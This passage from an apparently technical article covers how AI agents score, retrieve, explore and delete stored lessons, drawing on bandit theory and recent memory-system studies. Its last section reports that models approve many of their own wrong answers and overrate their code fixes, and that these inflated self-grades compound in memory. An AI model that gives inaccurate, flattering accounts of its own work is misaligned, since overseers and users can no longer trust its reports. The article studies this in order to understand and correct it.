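The long-run score measures an association between a lesson and success, not the lesson's effect, which is the difference between the success rate with the lesson and the rate the same runs would have had without it. "Save the file in the accounting folder" comes up every morning, so its score converges to the success rate of all exports, even if the agent would have found the folder anyway. Simsek acknowledges this and argues that favouring lessons that have accompanied successes should still improve results.

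Simsek's first experiment simulated 100 memories, each with a true usefulness between 0 and 1. In each of 10,000 episodes, the program retrieved eight memories at random and set the chance of success to their average usefulness plus some noise. The rank correlation between Memory Worth and true usefulness, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, reached 0.66 after 2,000 episodes and 0.89 after 10,000.

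That is a good result, but it took a lot of data. Each memory is shown with seven others, which dilute its influence on the outcome. Even the most useful memory should score only about (1 + 7 × 0.5)/8 = 0.56, and the least useful about 0.44. By the end, each memory had about 800 outcomes, so the typical random error in its score was less than 2 percentage points. After ten outcomes, the error is about 16 points, which is more than the gap between the best and worst memories. A new lesson's success count therefore mostly reflects luck and the other lessons shown with it.

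### Good lessons that appear only on hard tasks

Suppose the agent also has the lesson "split large exports into batches", which the system retrieves only on days with many orders. On those days, 30% of exports succeed without the lesson and 50% with it. On quiet days, 90% succeed whatever the agent reads. The batching lesson scores 0.50, while a useless note that is retrieved only on quiet days scores 0.90. This is confounding, as with the early fridge visits, but here the common cause is the difficulty of the task.

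Simsek's second experiment had 70 general memories of varying usefulness and 30 specialist memories with a high usefulness of 0.85. The base success rate was 78% on easy tasks and 28% on hard ones, and the specialists appeared only on hard tasks. Memory Worth had a rank correlation of −0.33 with true usefulness, so ranking memories by it would have been worse than ranking them at random. More episodes would not have helped, because the error comes from comparing memories used on tasks of different difficulty.

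Counting only the hard tasks raised the correlation to +0.14, still far below 0.89. Simsek suggests also adjusting for the base success rate within each group of tasks, but did not test this. The simulation supplied the labels "easy" and "hard", but a real system would have to infer them, perhaps by grouping similar requests.

Real agents face the same problem. Most of the household games in which Dixit and colleagues found repeated reflections were too hard for the agent even without its memory, so judging the reflections by a success count would have meant wrongly blaming them for the failures.

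### Useless lessons that accompany good ones

Another experiment paired a very useful memory (0.90) with a nearly useless one (0.05). When the program always retrieved them together, both scored about 0.49, and more counting could not separate them because their records were identical. Simsek then let the useful memory appear alone in some episodes. When it did so in 10% of episodes, the scores were 0.496 and 0.490. They differed meaningfully only at about 30%.

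Simsek warns against treating 30% as a general threshold, and the arithmetic of the simulation supports the warning. Episodes with both memories succeed at a rate of about (0.90 + 0.05 + 6 × 0.5)/8 = 49%, and episodes with only the useful one at (0.90 + 7 × 0.5)/8 = 55%. The useful memory's score moves from the first figure toward the second in proportion to the time it spends alone. The gap is therefore about 0.6 percentage points at 10% and 1.7 points at 30%. With enough episodes, even a small share apart would reveal the difference. (When the useful memory always appeared without its companion, it reached 0.546. Simsek describes this as not yet converged to 0.90, but 0.55 is where the theorem puts it.)

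Similarity search can retrieve an unhelpful lesson alongside a useful one without anyone planning it. Simsek's last experiment used 20 real sentences and a standard model for matching texts by meaning. For questions about reversing a list in Python, the search retrieved a sentence on list reversal and a general sentence about list methods that didn't help. After 3,000 episodes, both sentences scored 0.77.

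### When the score guides retrieval

The experiment most relevant to entrenchment let Memory Worth influence which memories the program retrieved. The program still drew memories at random, but higher scores improved a memory's odds, so one that got lucky early could have been used more and more. After 10,000 episodes, the scores' rank correlation with true usefulness reached about 0.90, slightly above the 0.89 from purely random retrieval. Making 5% or 10% of picks uniformly at random made almost no difference, and the scores stayed accurate even without them. Memories with inflated scores were retrieved more often and took part in more failures, which lowered their scores.

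This is good evidence that a self-reinforcing ranking need not entrench early errors, but the result depends on how the simulation chose memories. Once the scores had settled between about 0.44 and 0.56, the simulation retrieved the best memory at most about 1.5 times as often as the worst. Even a memory that had failed on its first retrieval, and so had a score of 0, was at least a fifth as likely to be retrieved as one with a score of 0.5, so a bad start delayed its next trial but didn't prevent it. This preference for high scores is far milder than the steep rules in urn models under which one lesson takes all later use.

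The program also recorded every outcome correctly, so a bad memory could not influence its own grade. Each memory's usefulness stayed fixed, and all 100 memories were present from the start with the same score, so no false lesson had an early advantage. Simsek notes that this setting has not been tested with memories whose usefulness changes or that are rarely needed.

The experiment with real sentences did give one memory a head start. It held facts about Czechoslovakia, and for the first 100 episodes it led to correct answers on most questions, giving it a Memory Worth of about 0.97. The questions then changed to ones about the country's dissolution, which the memory got wrong. Its Memory Worth fell to about 0.40 within a few hundred episodes and to 0.17 by the end, even though Memory Worth made up 40% of the retrieval score. Similarity made up the other 60%, which probably helped correct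 the memory's high rating, because the system kept retrieving it for questions about the country and it kept failing.

This works more slowly when the early record is longer. A memory with 58 successes in 60 runs needs 85 failures in a row for its success rate to fall to 0.40, and one with 580 successes in 600 runs needs 850.

Existing systems lack some of these protections. Codex and OpenClaw don't count outcomes, and both select memories by strict cut-offs rather than at random. In ACE, the playbook system of Zhang and colleagues, the model that attempts the task identifies which entries helped or misled it. This avoids giving every entry equal credit, but the credit depends on the model's judgment.

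The closest relative of Memory Worth is a research system by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemRL*. It gives each stored experience a value Q and updates it after every run with the reward r:

new Q = old Q + α(r − old Q)

The constant α sets how much the latest outcome counts toward a memory's Q value. Rewards come from the environment, such as whether code ran correctly, and every memory given to the model for a task receives the same reward. MemRL first finds memories similar to the task, then selects the few with the best combination of similarity and Q. A memory that narrowly misses selection gets no new evidence from that task, although it may be selected for a different one. The proof that the Q values settle assumes a stable mix of tasks.

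Averaged over four benchmarks, MemRL solved 79.8% of tasks at least once in ten passes, compared with 76.0% for the next-best memory system. Its Q values also correlated strongly with success rates (0.86), but the same correlation would appear if memories with high values belonged to easy tasks. Its developers acknowledge that when several memories are used together, it is unclear which ones deserve credit.

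### How much credit goes to bystanders

In real runs, most of the memories that share the credit may have had nothing to do with the result. *Delivered, Not Used* (Xu, Li and Xu, 2026) examined 8,000 runs in which a coding agent with one of three memory systems tried to fix bugs in real software projects. A second model read the records and judged whether each memory given to the agent was relevant, whether the agent acted on it and what followed.

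On average, 71.5–98.6% of the memory entries delivered to the agent were irrelevant, depending on the system, and the agent acted on only 0.4–4.1% of the entries. A score that credits every delivered entry would therefore give nearly all its points to entries the agent did not act on.

Even when the agent used a memory, the outcome was a poor guide to whether the memory had helped. Of the runs in which a memory helped, 23% still failed, and 5 of the 16 runs in which a memory did harm succeeded. About two thirds of the runs in which a memory helped were on tasks that the agent had solved in all four attempts without memory, so a success count would credit the memory for successes that the agent could probably have had without it. In 71 runs, the agent solved a task that it had failed four times without memory, but a memory helped in only 6 of those runs.

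These are a model's judgments about recorded runs, not experiments, so they can't prove what would have happened without a given memory. They can still help identify suspicious entries. In one system, two stored entries accounted for 7 of the 10 harmful uses, and each did harm every time the agent acted on it.

### Comparing runs with and without a lesson

The direct way to measure a lesson's effect is to run the same task twice from the same starting point, once with the lesson and once without it. Suppose that without "use the backup first", the exporter agent would start with the main exporter. If luck in the two runs is independent, the run with the lesson is the only one to succeed on the first try in 0.6 × 0.2 = 12% of pairs, and the run without it is the only one in 0.4 × 0.8 = 32%. The other 56% of pairs show no difference. The lesson's average effect is 0.12 − 0.32 = −0.20, and it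 takes about 40 pairs for an effect of this size to be two standard errors from zero. That is a lot of exports to test one lesson, but the result doesn't depend on which days were hard or which other lessons were present in both runs.

In *What Is This Memory Useful For?*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) applied this design to memories of web pages that an agent had visited. The system stored each memory without access to the later questions. A model with fixed weights then answered each question twice, once with the memory in its context and once without it. The context included the same four unrelated pages both times. The main experiment covered 60 memories and 1,157 memory-question pairs.

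Adding a memory that contained the answer turned a wrong answer into a right one in 36.0% of pairs. For similar questions that the memory didn't answer, the figure was 6.8%. Yang and colleagues also compared the two kinds of question within each memory, and found that the average gain was 0.33 higher when the memory contained the answer (95% interval 0.21 to 0.46). A page containing the answer should help, so this is mainly a check that the method works.

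In 84.8% of all pairs, the score was the same with and without the memory. Among memories that contained a sufficiently specific answer, the typical one answered just one of the questions. A success count combines those few useful appearances with many irrelevant ones.

The main difference remained positive when Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment in a new session (+0.50) and with a second model (+0.60). Individual pairs were less reliable, because moving the memory elsewhere in the context changed the verdict for 10% of them, so a designer should not delete a lesson after one bad comparison.

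The full text of the pages brought a gain of +0.32, compared with +0.06 for summaries and −0.05 for structured records, which included a field for a lesson. The last two figures were not clearly different from zero. The shorter versions had often dropped the fact needed to answer the question. This is only weak evidence against lessons, since the questions tested recall of facts and not how to carry out a task. On two coding benchmarks, even the full memories had no measurable effect.

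Other researchers have applied paired runs to skills, which are instruction documents and closer to lessons. In *SelfEvoSkill* (2026), an agent works from the same files with and without a skill. The system compares the actions and results of both runs with the task's stated requirements, then revises the skill without seeing the official score. Comparing the actions can reveal effects that don't show up in a pass rate. *Counterfactual Trace Auditing of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) points out that a skill may help an agent find the right file but also lead it to write an unnecessary one, and the two effects can cancel out.

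Removing one lesson at a time fails when two lessons do the same harm. If both Monday's note and the weekly summary recommend the backup, deleting either one changes nothing because the other still misleads the agent. *MeClear* (2026) proves this and assigns the blame using the Shapley value, a method from game theory. The method adds the lessons in every possible order and averages the effect of each. If the two lessons together reduce the agent's performance by Δ, whichever is added first gets −Δ and the other gets 0, so each averages −Δ/2. This requires many more runs, since three lessons have 8 possible combinations and eight have 256.

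*Causal Memory Policy* (Behnam and Wang, 2026) proposes a less demanding test that runs during ordinary tasks. The system reserves a few places in the context for memories picked at random, each with a known probability. It estimates a memory's effect as the average result with it minus the average result without it. Because the pick is random, a memory is as likely to be tested on a hard task as on an easy one. The estimates are rough, though. With two reserved places, 32 candidate memories and 90 tasks, each memory gets five or six trials, and for tasks that succeed half the time the standard error is about 22 percentage points.

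Even a precise average may be the wrong thing to measure. On one set of long conversations, Behnam and Wang found that making a separate estimate for each question ranked a memory the question required above one it didn't 78% of the time. Using one pooled score per memory did so 58% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from chance.

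## How lessons that are never tried again escape correction

A lesson can be scored by its results only if the agent uses it. Suppose the operations agent tries each exporter once and afterwards always uses the one with the higher success rate so far. Computer scientists call this rule greedy because it always takes the option that currently looks best. There is a 0.2 × 0.6 = 12% chance that the main exporter fails its trial and the backup passes. The main exporter's success rate is then 0%. The backup's rate will fall, but it can't reach 0% because it includes a success, so the agent never uses the main exporter again.

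The full probability of this lock-in is higher, at least 15%, because both exporters fail their trials in 8% of cases. If the agent then picks at random until one of them works, the backup works first in three out of seven of those cases and keeps its lead permanently. An agent stuck with the backup loses 20 first-try successes in every 100 exports, or 73 a year.

The agent's logs look normal. Its estimate for the backup settles at 60%, which is correct. Only its estimate for the main exporter is wrong, and the agent makes no new observations that could change it. In bandit theory, the mathematics of repeated choice between options with unknown payoffs, each option is called an arm. The proof in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) combines the same two events: early samples give a misleading picture of the other arms, and the average of a "decoy" arm stays close to its true value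 from then on. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) notes that greedy choice among a fixed number of arms typically has a positive probability of failure.

### Longer trials and larger stores

A longer trial period helps. The agent returns to the main exporter if the backup's average drops below the main exporter's. The backup's average settles near 60%, so the agent tries the main exporter again unless that exporter's record is below 60%. The chance of such a record at the end of the trial period is 20% after one trial, 5.8% after five, 3.3% after ten and 1.0% after twenty. Bad luck later on can still lower the record, so the overall risk is higher than these figures.

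Options that are closer in quality need more trials. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) includes an exercise to prove that greedy choice can fail even after initial exploration, with a probability at least proportional to the gap between the two options. The agent could also start each lesson with a few imaginary successes, so that one failure doesn't reduce its record to zero. With four each, Monday's results would leave the main exporter at 4 out of 5 and the backup at 5 out of 5. The backup's average would eventually drop below 80%, and the agent would try the main exporter again. But the main exporter could fail again by chance, and *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* cites proofs that greedy choice still fails when the learner is modestly optimistic.

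Greedy choice does much better when there are many similar options. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Algorithms in Multi-Armed Bandit with Many Arms* (2020) shows that, in one setting, the expected loss over T tasks with k arms grows no faster than the larger of √T and T/k, ignoring logarithmic factors. Over 10,000 tasks, T/k falls from 5,000 with two arms to 100 with 100 arms. When the leading arm's average drops below another's, the agent switches, and among 100 arms there is probably a very good one that never has a long enough bad run to lose the lead. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) calls this "free" exploration. A memory with dozens of interchangeable lessons about one task might benefit from it, but an agent with two exporters, or a single stored lesson about exports, gets almost none.

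### When giving up is rational

Even a careful agent may stop experimenting. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, studied a seller who doesn't know the demand for a product and can learn about it only by charging different prices. Fishman and Gandal (1992), in *Experimentation in a Duopoly*, summarise the result that the cost of experimenting typically prevents even an optimal seller from learning the whole truth.

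Their own model shows why. Suppose that customers are willing to pay either $10 or $15, and that the seller has two periods left. Charging $10 both times earns a certain $20 per customer. Charging $15 first reveals what customers will pay, but earns nothing in that period if the answer is $10. If the seller thinks $15 has probability q, the expected income from experimenting is

15q + [15q + 10(1 − q)] = 10 + 20q

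This exceeds $20 only if q is above 50%. A seller who thinks q is 40% therefore charges $10 in both periods and never finds out whether customers would have paid more. Rothschild called this the persistence of error.

A longer future makes experiments more worthwhile. With ten periods left, the seller should experiment if q is above 17%. But the threshold never reaches zero, and a similar limit applies to agents that value early successes more than later ones. *Bandit problems with infinitely many arms* (Berry, Chen and colleagues, 1997) cites a proof by Banks and Sundaram that whenever an optimal strategy for such an agent selects an arm, there is some chance that it will select that arm forever. A designer therefore can't sensibly aim to remove all risk of lock-in. Still, the exporter agent has hundreds of mornings ahead of it and a second tool to use when the first one fails, so giving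 up on the main exporter after one failure is much too early.

### Why false warnings last longer than false recommendations

People who overrate an option keep choosing it and discover their mistake, but people who underrate it avoid it and learn nothing more about it. In *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (2001), Denrell and March call this asymmetry the "hot stove effect", after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and afterwards avoided cold ones too. They argue that an apparent dislike of risk or change can come from learning itself, because people repeat actions that have worked.

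Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proved that the bias remains even when a learner samples an option less after a bad impression instead of avoiding it completely. Suppose the agent tries the main exporter once and, if it works, uses it nine more times. The table shows what the agent will believe on average, depending on how it reacts if the first trial fails.

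| Further uses after a first failure | Average final estimate of the main exporter |
|---|---|
| Nine | 80% |
| One | 73.6% |
| None | 65.6% |

If the agent uses a lesson nine more times after a failure, just as it does after a success, its estimate of the lesson's value is right on average. If it uses the lesson fewer times after a failure, first impressions that are too low get corrected less than those that are too high. Denrell also found that most learners who follow Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, underestimate an option's value. A better updating formula therefore doesn't remove the problem if the agent still chooses which lessons to try again.

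In a memory store, "avoid the main exporter" is a more dangerous error than "the backup always works" because it prevents the runs that would show it is wrong. An agent that believes the backup always works will keep using it and soon see an export fail. "Use the backup first" also steers an agent away from the main exporter, since an agent that follows it tests the backup every day and the main exporter only when the backup fails.

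The warning may even get a good outcome score. While the agent avoids the main exporter, the warning is present whenever the backup succeeds, so its Memory Worth would settle around 0.60. In Nakayashiki's experiment, lessons written after a chance failure changed the next choice far more than lessons written after a lucky success. Models therefore seem most ready to act on the false lessons that later experience is least likely to correct.

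A stored warning should therefore include the number of trials behind it, the date of the last trial and a date for the next. Months without a failure should not raise the warning's score if the agent avoided the tool during that time. Suppose the main exporter succeeds 80% of the time and the backup 60%, but the main exporter's record is 0 out of 1. If the agent retries it once a month, there is a 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% chance that the first two retries succeed, which would bring its record to 2 out of 3 and put it ahead of the backup. If the warning were true and the two rates were reversed, twelve retries a year would mean only 12 × 0.2 = 2.4 fewer successful exports on average.

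### Memories that the search never finds

A lesson can also go untested when nothing has ever gone wrong with it, because the search never places it before the model. Behnam and Wang built their Causal Memory Policy around this problem. They show that the value of keeping a memory in the store is a product:

utility = chance of retrieval × effect once retrieved

Suppose that "split large exports into batches" raises the success rate on large exports by 20 percentage points whenever the agent reads it. If the search finds the lesson for one large export in ten, storing it raises the success rate by 2 points on average. If the search never finds it, its utility is zero. A useless note that the agent reads every day also has a utility of zero, so the designer can't use the utility score to decide whether to delete an entry because it is useless or improve the search because the agent never finds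 it.

Randomly removing memories from the store and comparing the results doesn't solve this. If the search would not have retrieved a memory anyway, removing it doesn't change what the model reads. In a test on LongMemEval, a benchmark of questions about long chat histories, 52.2% of random removals left the retrieved text unchanged.

Behnam and Wang measured how often the search missed required memories, which hold the evidence needed to answer a benchmark question. It never retrieved 54% of them on LongMemEval and 67% on LoCoMo, another benchmark of long conversations. Mem0, a memory system already in use, never retrieved 28%. Showing the model more memories would be an inefficient fix. To recover half of the required memories it missed, Mem0 would have had to retrieve 138 memories at a time from stores that held 291 on average.

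Because the policy fills a few places in the context at random, even the lowest-ranked memories get some trials. Behnam and Wang checked how often a required memory had a higher estimated effect than one that wasn't required. Changing the store at random gave 0.54 and filling places in the context at random gave 0.66, compared with 0.50 for guessing. The gain came from memories that the search rarely or never found. For memories it found at least 80% of the time, the two methods did about equally well.

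That improvement may be hard to reproduce in a working system. Behnam and Wang filled the random places from a pool of about 32 to 36 candidates, and they made sure that the pool included the required memories. When they chose the pool by three practical rules instead, it included almost none of the required memories. The experiment shows that random retrieval can measure a neglected memory, but the designer still has to find the memories worth measuring. The tests also used facts from conversations, not lessons about how to act.

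### Why deletion needs stronger evidence

A system can later delete a useless lesson it kept, but if it deletes a useful one, it loses both the text and the chance to learn that the lesson was useful. It may also lose the record of past trials. *Learning and Self-Reinforcing Behavior* (Meyer and Zwiebel, 2007) models a decision maker who gains information for later decisions with each opportunity accepted and returns to a baseline with each one rejected. Deleting a lesson along with its trial record has much the same effect as a rejection in that model.

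Behnam and Wang's rule for deleting memories weighs the two errors using λ, the number of future tasks a memory could help with divided by the number of tasks until the system reconsiders the decision. If λ is 1, the errors are equally harmful, and the system should delete any memory whose estimated effect is negative. If λ is 10, it should delete a memory only when the estimate is at least about 0.9 standard errors below zero, and if λ is 100, about 1.7. A memory that has never been tried has an unlimited standard error, so the system keeps it.

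In Behnam and Wang's experiment with λ = 10, the rule reduced the number of required memories the system destroyed from 27 to 6. Part of the reduction came from deleting less overall, but the number lost per 100 deletions also fell, from 9.0 to 5.2. Even so, they don't recommend using their estimates to decide what to keep. Simple heuristics that never estimate a memory's effect marked required memories for deletion at no more than 0.11 times the rate expected by chance, compared with 0.68 times for the new estimates.

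Anand, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOIR*, also found deletion risky. They tested two ways of pruning a store of conversation memories and had a separate model audit the deletions. The model classified 84% of one method's deletions and 64% of the other's as losing information. The researchers removed both methods from their main system and archived originals instead of erasing them.

### Bonuses for lessons with few trials

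Random trials spend as much effort on hopeless lessons as on promising ones. An upper-confidence bonus is more selective. It ranks each lesson by how good it might plausibly be, given how little the agent knows about it. In Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RetroAgent*, the formula is

score = u + κ√(ln N / n)

Here u is the lesson's usefulness so far, n is how often the system has retrieved it, and N is the total number of retrievals across all lessons. The constant κ sets the strength of the bonus, and RetroAgent uses κ = 1. The system then takes a weighted average of this score and the lesson's similarity to the task.

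Suppose that after six exports, the backup lesson has three successes in five uses, and the main lesson has one use, which failed. If both match the task equally well and u is the plain success share, their scores are

backup: 0.60 + √(ln 6 / 5) = 0.60 + 0.60 = 1.20

main: 0 + √(ln 6 / 1) = 0 + 1.34 = 1.34

A greedy agent would choose the backup, but the bonus leads this agent to try the main exporter next. If it works, its score rises to 1.49 and the agent uses it again the next morning. If it fails, its score drops to 0.99 and the agent goes back to the backup for a while. Because ln N keeps growing, the main exporter's bonus grows while it is unused, so the agent always tries it again eventually.

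RetroAgent's results on WebShop, a simulated online shop, suggest that the bonus matters. Without memory, the agent bought the right product in 74.7% of tasks. The rate was 70.1% when the system retrieved lessons by similarity alone and 69.5% when it also ranked them by past usefulness. Adding the bonus to both raised it to 78.6%. The two memory versions without the bonus varied widely over three runs, so their order means little. Similarity search retrieved many lessons more than 15 times each, but with the bonus the system retrieved most lessons around five times.

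However, RetroAgent also trains the model's weights, and it runs half of its training attempts without any lessons. When Zhang and colleagues switched off the full system's memory after training, success on WebShop fell only from 78.9% to 76.8%, so most of the benefit had apparently moved into the weights. The experiment is therefore good evidence that varied experience helps during training, but weaker evidence about an agent that only changes its notes.

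MEMOIR leaves the weights alone. After each answer, it raises the importance of retrieved memories whose words appear in the answer. Anand and colleagues recognised that this favours memories that the system already retrieves often, and added a bonus of

0.05 × √(ln(1 + t) / (1 + n))

where t is the number of questions so far. After 100 questions, a memory that the system has never retrieved gets a bonus of 0.107, and one that it has retrieved ten times gets 0.032. Similarity runs from 0 to 1, so the bonus can reorder memories that match about equally well but can't rescue one that matches badly.

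Anand and colleagues measured how much of the evidence for each LoCoMo question appeared among the top five memories. Without importance updates, the figure was 58.82%. Updates alone added 0.42 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Updates with the bonus added 1.13 points, or 1.50 when the system ignored answers in which the model had little confidence. This pattern fits the idea that credit needs exploration, but they didn't test the difference between 0.42 and 1.13 directly. The gain was larger for questions that require combining several memories, at 7.17 points.

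Letting importance fade with age worsened retrieval for these harder questions. The share of their evidence in the top five was 5.92 points lower than without fading, although the overall share fell by only 0.28 points. Two other restrictions on credit, one of which withheld it until a memory had earned it repeatedly, lowered the share by 4.60 and 5.26 points. Some memories are needed for only one question, many sessions later, and by then their score has faded. Anand and colleagues therefore let importance rise but never fall. This protects rarely used memories, but a memory that gained importance by mistake never loses it through later failures. Their main safeguard against outdated facts is a separate, optional step that retires a memory when a newer one contradicts it. In a preliminary test, this step prevented 68 of 82 retrievals of outdated memories.

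### Demoting what the system retrieves too often

A system can also give neglected lessons a chance by lowering the scores of the popular ones. This is the opposite of how Codex uses its counts. Hu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Memory Index Evolution for Agents*, add a layer to existing memory systems that multiplies each memory's retrieval score by

1 − λₚ × n / (n + κ)

In this formula, n is the number of times the layer has demoted the memory. The constant κ sets how quickly the penalty grows, and λₚ sets its maximum. Suppose κ is 5 and λₚ is 0.5. After five demotions, a memory with a score of 0.70 drops by a quarter to 0.525, below a memory at 0.60 that the system has never shown. With this λₚ, a memory's score never falls by more than half, however often the layer demotes it.

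The simplest version demotes every memory that the search returns. A more careful version uses a small trained model to select which of them to demote. Hu and colleagues tested both with five memory systems on three benchmarks. The trained version improved the answers in all 15 combinations, by 0.70 to 3.37 percentage points, though most of these results are reported without error margins. The simple version improved all five systems on LoCoMo, by 0.38 to 2.87 points. On GroupMem, which tests memory of group conversations, it made three of the five worse, by up to 1.07 points. Hu and colleagues explain that the simple version can demote memories that are returned often because they are useful.

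That risk is greater for lessons about recurring tasks. Different questions about a conversation usually need different memories, so showing the same one repeatedly is a bad sign. But an agent that exports orders every morning should read "use the main exporter first" each time, and simple counting would penalise this correct lesson for appearing often. The designer would have to exempt lessons with a good record of outcomes, which requires a reliable score.

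Hu and colleagues also found that retrieval worked better when old penalties faded gradually than when they accumulated without limit. Fading did harm in MEMOIR, but its scores are rewards, so fading pushes rarely used memories further down, while fading a penalty lets demoted memories move back up. Both findings support keeping old memories retrievable. Neither method can help if the search leaves a memory out of the candidate list, since demotion only reorders that list.

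### When live trials cost too much

The exporter agent loses little by exploring. If it picks an exporter at random on 10% of mornings, it uses the worse one on 5% of all mornings and loses about four successful exports a year, compared with 73 if it is stuck with the backup. A failed trial also does little damage here, because the agent can switch to the other exporter a minute later.

After Monday's failure, the agent should still give a 27% probability to the main exporter being the better one. Finding out whether it is would add, on average, at most about 0.27 × 0.2 × 365 = 20 successful exports over a year. A gain of that size justifies several trials that take a few minutes each, but not even one that might pay a supplier twice or delete a customer's records. The agent should probably obey a warning such as "never run the clean-up script on the live database" even though it may be false.

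Adding a lesson to the model's context is milder than forcing the agent to act on it. The model may sensibly ignore a random lesson, and then the trial does no harm but provides little evidence of whether the advice works. The lesson also takes up space that a more relevant one could have used. Behnam and Wang acknowledge that filling places at random can make individual answers worse, and the person who gets a worse answer may not benefit from the resulting estimate.

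A designer can move risky trials to a test copy of the system, rerun old tasks with known results, or have a person approve each trial. RetroAgent explored in simulated environments. An agent can also explore only on live tasks that it can undo, but this biases the evidence if those tasks are also the easy ones. Results from a test copy can mislead too, because the failure that led to the warning may depend on something the copy lacks, such as the live server's load at the end of the month. A successful trial on a test copy therefore justifies a small, supervised run on the real system, but not deleting the warning.

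## What happens when agents grade their own work

Another trial can correct a false lesson only if the agent can tell how the trial went. The operations agent can tell with exports, but suppose it also answers managers' questions about the order database, such as "How many orders from Lyon were late last month?" The agent writes a database query, runs it and reports 212. If the query counted the wrong column, nobody may notice, because the manager doesn't know the right number.

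Benchmarks come with correct answers, but in everyday use there is often no correct answer available when the agent writes to its memory, so the system stores a self-grade instead. In ReasoningBank, the memory system whose instructions Nakayashiki tested, a model reads each trajectory and decides whether the run succeeded. *ReasoningBank* (2025) acknowledges that these verdicts can be wrong, especially on ambiguous tasks, but suggests that the system works despite these errors.

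Random grading errors in both directions would mostly slow learning. But a model that writes a query using the wrong column for the delivery date will probably make the same mistake when it checks the query, and so mark it correct.

### How often models approve their own mistakes

In *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026) had models answer factual questions and grade their own answers without seeing the correct ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 approved 31% of its wrong answers, GPT-5.4 approved 41% and GPT-5.4-mini 54%. The researchers call this rate the grader's leniency, but warn against ranking the models by it because they didn't establish the correct answers in the same way for each model.

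The number of false successes in the store also depends on how hard the questions are. In one set of 300 answers by Haiku, the model approved 144, of which only 15 were correct. It therefore approved at least 45% of its wrong answers in this set, so the model's 31% rate isn't fixed.

Coding agents also overrate their work. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had models estimate the chance that a finished code fix was correct, on 100 software tasks. GPT-5.2 Codex's estimates averaged 73%, while 35% of the fixes worked. The figures were 77% and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (October 2026) found that agents still overestimate their results on average and that more reasoning has virtually no effect on this.

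For a memory that ranks its lessons, overconfidence matters less than whether right answers get higher grades than wrong ones. If a model overrated every fix by 40 points, the ranking would stay the same. But in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, the three models gave a working fix a higher estimate than a faulty one only about 58%, 51% and 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Telling the models to look for bugs before giving an estimate helped somewhat. The share of faulty fixes that received an estimate of 70% or more fell from 72% to 45%. But GPT-5.2 Codex lowered its estimates for working and faulty fixes by about the same amount, which wouldn't help rank the fixes. The other two models lowered their estimates more for faulty fixes, but with 100 tasks this difference could be chance.

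### How an inflated grade spreads

Asadolahi and colleagues use the name "Echo Gap" for a combination of two things: wrong memories get inflated scores, and the agent reuses the most inflated ones most. They treat a memory's influence on the agent as a product:

influence = chance of retrieval × trust once retrieved

An inflated score can raise either factor. To calculate the effect on retrieval, they compare an honest store, in which right memories score 1 and wrong ones 0, with an inflated store in which the wrong ones score b. The system picks memories at random with weights of e^(score/T), where a smaller T makes the ranking stricter. With W wrong and R right memories, inflation multiplies the chance of retrieving a wrong one by

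e^(b/T) × (W + R·e^(1/T)) / (W·e^(b/T) + R·e^(1/T))

This factor is never more than e^(b/T). Suppose there are 10 wrong and 90 right memories and T is 0.5. In the honest store, the system retrieves a wrong memory 1.5% of the time. If the system has graded all the wrong memories as successes, so that b is 1, the rate rises to 10%, nearly seven times as high. This increase is part of the Echo Gap and follows almost directly from ranking memories by score.

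Many systems search memory only for similar wording, but an entry's score can still do harm if the agent sees it. Suppose the search finds last month's faulty query about late orders. The agent can treat the entry as a warning and look for a different column if it is labelled a failure, but will probably use the same column again if it is labelled a success.

If τ(Q) is the agent's trust in a memory with score Q, inflating a wrong memory's score from 0 to b multiplies its influence by τ(b)/τ(0). This factor is 3 for an agent that copies 60% of the entries labelled as successes and 20% of those labelled as failures. If the system both ranks memories by score and shows the score to the agent, the ranking and trust factors multiply, giving about 20 in this example.

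The proof is simple, and most of the result follows directly from the assumption that agents trust high scores more. The result also describes the memory store at only one moment. Whether errors build up over time depends on what the agent writes to it next.

### Compounding without runaway

Call the memories that the grader has approved "trusted", and let p be the share of them that are wrong. In Asadolahi and colleagues' feedback model, the agent's error rate on new tasks is

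e = e₀ + κp

Here e₀ is the error rate when every trusted memory is right, and κ (kappa) is how much the error rate would rise if they were all wrong. The grader approves wrong answers at a rate ℓ, its leniency, and right answers at a rate s, its sensitivity. The wrong share of newly trusted memories is therefore

eℓ / (eℓ + (1 − e)s)

Suppose the agent's values are e₀ = 0.3, κ = 0.38, ℓ = 0.4 and s = 0.9. Without feedback, it would add 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 wrong and 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 right memories per task, so 16% of the trusted ones would be wrong. But those wrong memories raise the error rate to 0.3 + 0.38 × 0.16 = 36%, which raises the wrong share of the next batch to 20%, and so on. The process settles when the new share equals the old one, which is a solution of

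κ(ℓ − s)p² + (e₀(ℓ − s) + s − κℓ)p − e₀ℓ = 0

For these values, p is 21.5%. The table shows how the store gets there if each round of new memories replaces the previous one.

| Round | Wrong share, starting with only right memories | Wrong share, starting with only wrong memories |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0% | 100% |
| 1 | 16.0% | 48.6% |
| 2 | 20.1% | 29.5% |
| 3 | 21.1% | 23.7% |
| 4 | 21.4% | 22.1% |
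| Long run | 21.5% | 21.5% |

Feedback makes the store worse than the grader's leniency alone would, but the damage is limited, and a bad start doesn't last. Asadolahi and colleagues prove that the resting point is stable if

κℓs / (e(ℓ − s) + s)² < 1

where e is the error rate at that point. In the example the left side is 0.27, so each round shrinks a small deviation to about a quarter. A store that never deletes anything recovers more slowly. By Franchini's formula for urns, an early excess of wrong memories then shrinks like n^−0.73, which means that it falls to about a fifth when the number of trusted memories grows tenfold.

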